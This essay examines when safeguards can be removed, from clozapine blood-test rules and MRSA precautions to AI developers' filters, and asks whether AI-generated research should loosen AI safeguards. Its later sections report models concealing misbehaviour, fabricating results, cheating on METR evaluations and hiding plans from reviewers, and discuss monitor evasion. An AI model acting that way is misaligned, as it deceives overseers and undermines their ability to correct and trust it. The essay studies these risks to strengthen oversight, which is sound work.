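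Clozapine is the only drug approved in the United States for schizophrenia that other drugs have failed to control. In the trial that supported its approval, 30% of patients responded to it, compared with 4% on another antipsychotic. But it can cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. Preusch, Hill and colleagues (2026) report in *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* that 17 patients in Finland lost these cells in 1975, within months of the drug's introduction there, and eight died.

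The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 but restricted its distribution. Under the final version of these restrictions, patients had blood tests every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that. Doctors had to complete training before prescribing clozapine and report the test results to a central registry before a pharmacy could supply more.

This system partly broke down before the FDA removed it. When six programmes merged into one in 2015, technical problems threatened to interrupt patients' treatment, so the FDA stopped enforcing some of the requirements. The lapse lasted about nine years and produced evidence that nobody could have collected under full enforcement. The FDA (2024) reported in a briefing paper for its advisers that new patients in two sets of insurance data had a median of 2.1 and 3.1 tests a month instead of the recommended four. It found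 very few deaths.

The FDA asked whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether doctors now understood it better, and how often they did the tests. The best evidence on the risk came from a study of 6,488 veterans who started clozapine between 1999 and 2023 (FDA 2024). About 4 in 1,000 developed severe neutropenia in the first year, compared with 13 in 1,000 on the drug's 1989 label. Researchers who reviewed the records found one death definitely due to clozapine.

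One death among 6,488 patients is compatible with a true risk as high as about 1 in 1,200. Most of the veterans who stayed on the drug also had frequent blood tests, so the study doesn't show how risky clozapine is without testing. The FDA concluded that the risk had not changed and that doctors should keep testing. It asked its advisers whether doctors still needed to report the results and complete the training.

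In November 2024 the advisers voted 14 to 1 that the reporting was unnecessary, and 14 to 1 that the training was, according to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024). The one member who voted to keep the reporting thought a simpler version could still be useful in the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest. In February 2025 the FDA told doctors and pharmacies that it no longer expected them to take part. The programme formally ended on 13 June (FDA, 2025), almost 36 years after the drug was approved.

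Preusch and colleagues found that the average rate of new clozapine prescriptions gradually rose afterward, from 9.9 to 15.0 per 10,000 patients a month. However, the average number of new patients fell from 154 to 140 a month. The rate rose because the number of people in the database who could have started the drug fell even faster, which may have more to do with the database than with the FDA. So it is uncertain whether access improved.

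It is also unknown whether more patients have died, because the study did not measure neutropenia and the FDA ended the registry that collected the test results. The FDA asks doctors and patients to report side effects voluntarily, but this kind of reporting missed most of the harm from Vioxx. The agency could repeat its studies of medical records, but its announcement gives no date. Even a good study might miss a change in deaths, because if 10,000 people start clozapine each year and one in 6,500 dies from neutropenia, doubling the risk would add only one or two deaths a year.

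Japan and Europe have relaxed blood-testing requirements for patients who have taken clozapine for a long time. *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan* reports that the most severe form of neutropenia was about 70 times rarer by the third year of treatment than in the first. An American study of veterans found a smaller decline, which is a reason to keep some testing.

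### Hospital patients who carry MRSA

Methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) is a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, and many people carry it without being ill. Hospitals try to stop it spreading with "contact precautions". Staff wear gowns and gloves around carriers and often give them a separate room. In a 2015 survey, only 7% of hospitals had stopped using these precautions routinely (Martin, Morgan and colleagues, 2024, *Contact precautions for MRSA and VRE*).

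A 695-bed hospital in Pittsburgh stopped using gowns and gloves as contact precautions in December 2020. Karunakaran, Pless and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of discontinuation of contact precautions*, found that MRSA infections fell from 4.22 to 2.98 per 10,000 patient days. The change is unlikely to have caused the fall, so something else probably improved at the same time, which could have hidden some harm. To check, the researchers sequenced the bacteria's DNA and identified patients who had caught MRSA from one another. They found 7 such cases in the eight months before the change and 11 in the twelve months after it. With so few cases, the data are consistent with anything from a 70% fall in the rate to more than a doubling.

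Hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs provided a larger test. They had screened all patients for MRSA and isolated carriers since 2007. When COVID-19 arrived, the department let each hospital suspend any of these measures to free laboratories for coronavirus tests and save protective equipment (McCauley, Evans and colleagues 2023, *Active surveillance and contact precautions for preventing MRSA healthcare-associated infections*). In July 2020, about 20% of the hospitals were still using all the measures.

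Khader, Haroldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Changes in Facility Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus (MRSA) Infection Rates*, compared 121 of these hospitals over two years. In the simplest analysis, hospitals that suspended all the measures had 48% more infections than those that suspended none. But hospitals that suspended the measures also tended to have had more infections before the pandemic. In the analysis that fitted the data best, the difference was 13%, and the true figure could plausibly be anything from 11% fewer infections to 43% more, so this is at most weak evidence that the precautions were useless. *Update on infection prevention in the ICU* cites a study by Evans and colleagues that linked removing the precautions in intensive care to higher infection rates.

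Most of the hospitals brought back what they had suspended, and by June 2022, 57% were using all the measures again. Some may have done so because these were still the department's normal policy. American guidelines also still recommend contact precautions. The *SHEA/IDSA/APIC Practice Recommendation* allows for some hospitals modifying them, but recommends that those hospitals assess their own risks and keep monitoring. That seems wise, since MRSA bloodstream infections in England reached a 14-year high in 2024–25, according to *A Risk-Based Isolation Strategy for MDR-Endemic Facilities with Limited Resources*. Nobody has shown that fewer precautions caused the rise.

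### Peanuts for infants

In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to give peanuts to children under three who were at high risk of allergies. The advice was meant to prevent peanut allergy, but it probably caused some cases. It also kept the families who followed it from discovering the mistake.

One clue came in 2008, when researchers reported that peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish schoolchildren in Britain as in Israel, where infants often eat peanut snacks. The academy withdrew its advice that year for lack of evidence, but did not tell parents to introduce peanuts early.

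In the LEAP trial, published in 2015, Gideon Du Toit and colleagues randomly assigned 640 infants with severe eczema, egg allergy or both to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until they were five. By then 17.2% of those told to avoid peanut were allergic to it, compared with 3.2% of those told to eat it. In 2017 an expert panel sponsored by the NIH completed the 17-year reversal by recommending that infants start eating peanut early, at four to six months for those at the highest risk.

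Data from outside the trial are encouraging but less dramatic. In a 2025 study of American medical records, Gabryszewski and colleagues found that diagnoses of peanut allergy in young children fell by more than 40% after the advice changed. In Melbourne, where researchers tested infants directly, the share with peanut allergy fell only from 3.1% to 2.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

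### What stayed in place

None of these changes took away all the protection.

| What ended | What remained | How people could detect harm | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict containment for most gene-splicing experiments | Containment for riskier experiments, and local safety committees | NIH experiments on the risks | The regular revisions could also tighten the rules |
| Compulsory training and reporting of blood tests for clozapine | Recommended tests and a prominent warning | Voluntary reports and medical records, but no registry | The FDA would have to set up a new programme |
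| Gowns, gloves and separate rooms for MRSA carriers | Hand hygiene, and gowns for contact with body fluids | Infection counts, screening and, in Pittsburgh, DNA sequencing | Hospitals could bring the measures back, and many did |
| Advice to avoid peanuts | Allergy tests before the first peanut for the infants at highest risk | Surveys and medical records | Doctors could change the advice again |

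Monitoring was weakest in the clozapine case, because the FDA ended the safeguard and the main record of its results at the same time. The agency could have kept a registry for a sample of patients without making any prescription depend on it.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Officials can also plan for removal when they adopt a safeguard. The simplest way is to set an expiry date, as with the terror alerts that replaced the colour-coded scale. The safeguard then ends unless it is renewed, so its supporters have to justify keeping it.

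An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to keep a measure, but it doesn't make them review it first. When Congress expanded surveillance powers after the September 11th attacks, it set 16 provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. In February 2010 the Senate extended the other two, along with a related power from 2004, for another year by voice vote and without debate. All three lapsed in March 2020 because the House and Senate could not agree on how to extend them again. Renewal can therefore be a formality for years, and a measure can then lapse for reasons that have little to do with whether it works.

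Scheduled reviews can also become a formality. Clozapine's manufacturers submitted at least seven assessment reports on the single programme that replaced the six original ones. The reports showed that participating doctors followed the testing schedule closely, but could not show what happened to patients whose doctors did not participate. The NIH's reviews led to more changes, probably because outsiders could submit a specific proposal to the committee and an official had to publish a decision on it.

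### Exit criteria and trial removals

Exit criteria work best when somebody can measure whether they have been met. When the Pittsburgh hospital still isolated carriers, it could remove a patient's MRSA label after three negative nose swabs in a row, taken at least a day apart. At least 30 days also had to have passed since the last positive test, and a week since any antibiotic that acts on MRSA. But such a criterion fails if nobody does the tests, and in a typical month the hospital's staff took only about 56% of the weekly swabs they were supposed to.

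Trial removals produce the evidence needed for an exit criterion. In *Targeted vs Standard Contact Precautions and Transmission of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus*, a pilot study, one intensive care unit switched every two months between isolating all carriers and isolating only patients with highly transmissible infections. Because the schedule was fixed, the switches did not depend on how many infections the unit had. This avoided the main problem with comparing the veterans' hospitals.

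Trial removals are good for testing safeguards against common harms but nearly useless for testing safeguards against rare disasters, because a trial needs many cases to detect a modest increase. A trial that removed precautions in half its hospitals would need about 3,450 infections in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in infections, even if the hospitals were otherwise identical. Khader and colleagues counted 1,708 infections across 121 hospitals in two years. Detecting a 30% rise would take only about 460.

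### One in, one out

Some governments require officials to remove old rules whenever they add a new one. In 2001 British Columbia began counting every regulatory requirement and told ministries to drop two for each one they added. The policy cut the total by more than a third in three years.

Counting rules doesn't show which ones were worth keeping, though, and officials can choose what to count. In 2017 the Trump administration claimed to have taken 22 deregulatory actions for every new regulation, but it included minor deregulatory actions while counting only significant new rules. A company under the same policy could meet its quota by abolishing an inspection that prevents accidents and keeping hazard cards that nobody reads. The policy is safer if the quota sets only how many safeguards officials must examine, and they use evidence to choose which ones to remove.

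### Provisional safeguards at AI developers

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), before it had established that the model needed them. Its policy called for ASL-3 once a model could substantially help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models, so it applied ASL-3 as a "precautionary and provisional" measure. The safeguards included filters against weapons-related requests and stronger security against theft of the model's weights.

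Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. This exit criterion is hard to meet. Anthropic's tests remained ambiguous, and the provisional protections have stayed in place, even after it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Keeping them may well have been right, because the newer models were more likely to be dangerous.

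Developers have loosened other safeguards. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had made ChatGPT fairly restrictive out of concern for users' mental health and could now safely relax most of those restrictions. Outsiders could not check this claim when he made it, because OpenAI did not publish figures on how its model handled conversations about mental health until about two weeks later.

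Anthropic's easing of its cybersecurity filters for Fable 5.1 is closer to a removal based on published evidence, because the company released test results with the model. Those results mainly showed that the remaining filters were hard to get past, which doesn't establish that the dropped restrictions were unnecessary. As with the training pauses of 2026, the company decided for itself whether the evidence was good enough. No AI developer appears to have loosened a deployed safeguard through a process like the clozapine review, in which the regulator published its data beforehand and outside advisers voted in public.

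Unlike the FDA, developers can run a looser filter on recorded requests and see what it would have let through, without sending anyone a dangerous answer. The test would not show how attackers would behave once they knew about the change, so developers would still need to loosen the filter in stages and watch for new kinds of misuse.

The two halves of ASL-3 also call for different exit criteria. A developer that loosens a filter too far can restore it within hours, at least on a model it runs on its own computers, but if it relaxes security and someone steals the weights, it cannot get them back. Good evidence from a staged trial could be enough to justify loosening the filter, but relaxing security should require independent reviewers to agree that the model is not dangerous.

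## Should AI-generated findings be allowed to loosen safeguards?

AI systems may soon produce much of the evidence on whether a safeguard for AI is still needed, and they can already produce safety research faster than people can check it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise 1,601 ways of training models to behave better. An expert who spent one working day rerunning each one would need about seven years to check them all.

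A developer might immediately adopt every AI-generated finding that favours a new safeguard, but require a person to review every finding against an old one. This would create a precautionary ratchet that adds safeguards as fast as AI systems can produce findings in their favour. No developer appears to have reported dropping a safeguard because an AI system's research found it unnecessary, so there is only indirect evidence on whether doing so would be wise.

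### Why loosening findings need harder checks

There are reasons to be suspicious when an AI system concludes that a safeguard on AI systems can be removed. The safeguard may restrict the system itself or its successors, so the system may gain from its removal. We treat a drug company's study of its own drug with similar caution. Training that rewards finished tasks can favour whatever removes obstacles to finishing them, even if the system has no desire for freedom.

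Some models have misled people about their work. METR (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, wrote that OpenAI had told it about incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that there were cases of the model "fabricating research results". Neither source describes a model skewing a study of its own safeguards, which would be direct evidence.

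Copies of one model are also likely to share errors, so a finding that a hundred copies agree on may be little more reliable than a finding from one. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) used the same basic approach. The agents had read the same survey of earlier research and could see each other's results, so this convergence doesn't prove that they would reach the same ideas independently. But a developer that used AI researchers would probably let them see each other's results too.

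Shared errors also affect findings that support tightening safeguards, but they do more damage when they lead to loosening. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. Suppose there are four layers, and each independently misses one attack in ten. Only one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. If the developer drops two layers because of the same mistaken assumption, one in 100 gets through.

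Models also cheat on the tests used to evaluate them. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
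|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Suppose a developer's policy required stricter security for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. This model would fall below the threshold under METR's usual method but above it under the other two. An AI system that decided what counted as cheating would in effect decide whether the safeguard applied.

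METR was somewhat reassured by the misbehaviour it learned about, because it was overt and OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. This worry is reasonable, but it could easily produce a ratchet, in which bad behaviour justifies tightening safeguards but good behaviour doesn't justify loosening them. Avoiding this requires evidence that a model cannot easily fake. METR thinks finding out whether models have merely become better at evading monitors would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

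### What AI systems can do as safety researchers

Chen and colleagues tested agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the agents did well when they had a score to improve. Each agent tried to correct one failing, such as deception, in a small model. It proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and submitted the result for scoring, and could repeat this for up to 48 hours. For all ten failings, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test that the agents had never seen.

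The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failings. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. But the people had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods had been equally good, luck alone would have put the best score more than 2.5 standard deviations too high. The highest score from many safety reviews is too high for the same reason.

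Some agents tried to exploit this noise. Of the 39 methods flagged for cheating (2.4% of the total), 26 involved resubmitting unchanged work to try for a luckier score. Others involved training data that imitated the test, or attempts to hide a banned plan from the reviewer. The reviewer that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so the true rate could be higher if the model overlooks tricks it would use itself.

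One result from this study comes close to showing that a safeguard is unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared about 2,400 training examples for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on tests of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. These scores do not show that most of the full training was unnecessary, because the tests covered only the ten failings that Sonnet was trying to correct. Chen and colleagues warn that the result does not directly apply to alignment as a whole.

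Agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model usage, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results and rejected both of the agents' studies, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

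The agents did all the engineering but judged the evidence badly. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, saw no effect, and presented the lack of effect as a discovery. One tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal signals and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that study, called this "a huge leap".

The same mistake would be dangerous in research on safeguards, because "this safeguard makes no difference" is also a claim of no effect. Suppose a monitor prevents one serious incident in every 500 long tasks. An agent that runs 200 tasks without the monitor has a 67% chance of seeing no incident. It would need to run about 1,500 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

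Checks for cheating would not catch this kind of error. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents dropped their more marketable claims when experiments failed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even without sabotage, automated safety research could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a model is safe.

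Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the studies. However, a rerun of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. While the agents were still working, AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the graders later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. AI reviewers might therefore help people decide which findings to reject, but the test included no good papers, so it is unclear whether they would have recognised one.

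None of these studies compared the accuracy of AI-generated findings that support loosening safeguards with the accuracy of those that support tightening them. The case for checking findings that support loosening more strictly therefore depends on their consequences and on the AI system's possible interest in them.

### The review queue

A hypothetical example shows the effect of checking only the findings that favour loosening safeguards. Each month, AI systems produce 100 findings in favour of adding a safeguard and 100 in favour of removing one, and 80% of each kind are right. The developer adopts every finding in favour of adding a safeguard without checking it. Its staff can check ten of the findings in favour of removal each month, and they always reach the correct answer.

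After a year, the developer has added 1,200 safeguards, of which 240 are mistakes. Its staff have checked 120 loosening findings and removed 96 safeguards as a result. But 960 of the year's loosening findings were correct, so 864 safeguards that should have been removed are still in place. Adding the 240 mistakes brings the number of needless safeguards to 1,104.

Suppose it accepts every loosening finding instead. All 960 needless safeguards go, but so do 240 that it needed. If each of those mistakes carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

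1 − 0.999²⁴⁰ ≈ 21%.

Loosening a safeguard on the basis of one AI-generated finding that nobody has checked has an 80% chance of lifting a needless burden and a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a disaster. That is worthwhile only if the disaster would be less than 4,000 times as bad as the burden. If a needless safeguard costs $10,000 over its lifetime, the disaster would have to cost less than $40 million. A developer could accept that gamble for a filter that sometimes blocks harmless questions, but not for the security of its most dangerous model.

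### Ways to clear the queue

The developer could keep the human checks but do the most valuable ones first. Suppose ten of each month's 100 loosening findings would save 50 hours of work each, and the other 90 would save one hour each. Those ten would account for about 85% of the possible saving, compared with about 10% for ten findings picked at random.

Ranking findings by how burdensome the safeguard is adds no risk as long as people still check each finding properly, and a developer can measure extra computing or blocked requests more easily than safety. But some of the most burdensome safeguards are also the most important. OpenAI's new monitoring uses so much computing that it would be near the top of such a list, and reviewers might need a month to check a finding about it.

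The staff should also check a sample of the findings that tighten safeguards. If they moved two of their ten monthly checks to new safeguards, they would expect to find about five mistaken ones a year but give up about 19 correct loosenings. Although that looks like a bad trade, the sample would also show whether the 80% figure was right. If half the sampled findings were wrong, the developer would know it was adding about 600 needless safeguards a year and should stop adopting new ones unchecked. Sampling could also catch a new safeguard that benefits the system, such as an AI monitor that replaces a human one.

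Independent replication can check far more findings than people can. Suppose a second system judges each finding that favors loosening a safeguard and is right 80% of the time, and the developer acts only when both systems agree. The developer could also remove a safeguard on a trial basis and restore it if something goes wrong. The table shows what each approach would achieve in the example.

| Policy for loosening findings | Correct ones adopted in a year | Mistaken ones adopted | Yearly chance of disaster |
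|---|---|---|---|
| People check ten a month | 96 | 0 | 0% |
| Accept everything | 960 | 240 | 21% |
| Accept what a second, independent system confirms | 768 | 48 | 4.7% |
| The same, but the second system repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 768 | 144 | 13% |
| Try out every removal and catch nine mistakes in ten before they do harm | 960 | 24 | 2.4% |

To avoid shared errors, the developer should use a different model for the replication, preferably from another company, and have it collect its own data.

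The last row is probably too optimistic, because trials often miss rare disasters. The studies by Chen, Kirgis and their colleagues did not test any of these remedies on real safeguards, so the table shows only what follows from the assumptions.

Still, the example suggests that AI-generated findings could be used to loosen a safeguard that a developer can quickly restore, provided that a different system has confirmed the findings and a trial has found no problem. If a mistake would be permanent, people should check the evidence themselves, even if the review queue is long.

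### Safety cases

People checking that evidence need to know what each safeguard is for. A safety case is one way to set this out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term for training as well as deployment.

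On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes guiding principles for frontier AI training safety"), several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The run's managers would be accountable for the safety case, including in their performance reviews.

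Suppose three reviewers each independently miss a fifth of the dangerous runs and wrongly block a tenth of the safe ones. If any one of them can block a run, 0.8% of dangerous runs would get through and 27% of safe ones would be blocked. The 0.8% figure depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If an AI system wrote the safety case and all three relied on the same flawed experiment, the share of dangerous runs that got through could be close to 20%.

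A contributor to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* objects that asking people to argue for safety invites motivated reasoning. The objection is stronger if an AI system writes the safety case that would allow it to continue training. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by including dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", exercises in which people imagine a project has failed and explain why. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi calls the full list a good one to aspire to but doubts that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

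A safety case could also help a developer remove safeguards. If its argument still holds without one of the protections, that protection is a good candidate for removal. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists only measures that add protection, such as tamper-proof records and live monitoring, and no procedure for removing a safeguard. The guidelines also don't cover deployment, where users encounter the filters they complain about.

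Outside assessors may provide some of the evidence that METR could not get from an ordinary pre-release test. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether models have tried to do so, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

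OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. As thezvi points out, the assessors still get less than the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Even so, if Apollo finds that monitors would detect subversion and that models have not attempted it, that would be a much better reason to relax a safeguard than a study written by the model that the safeguard restrains.
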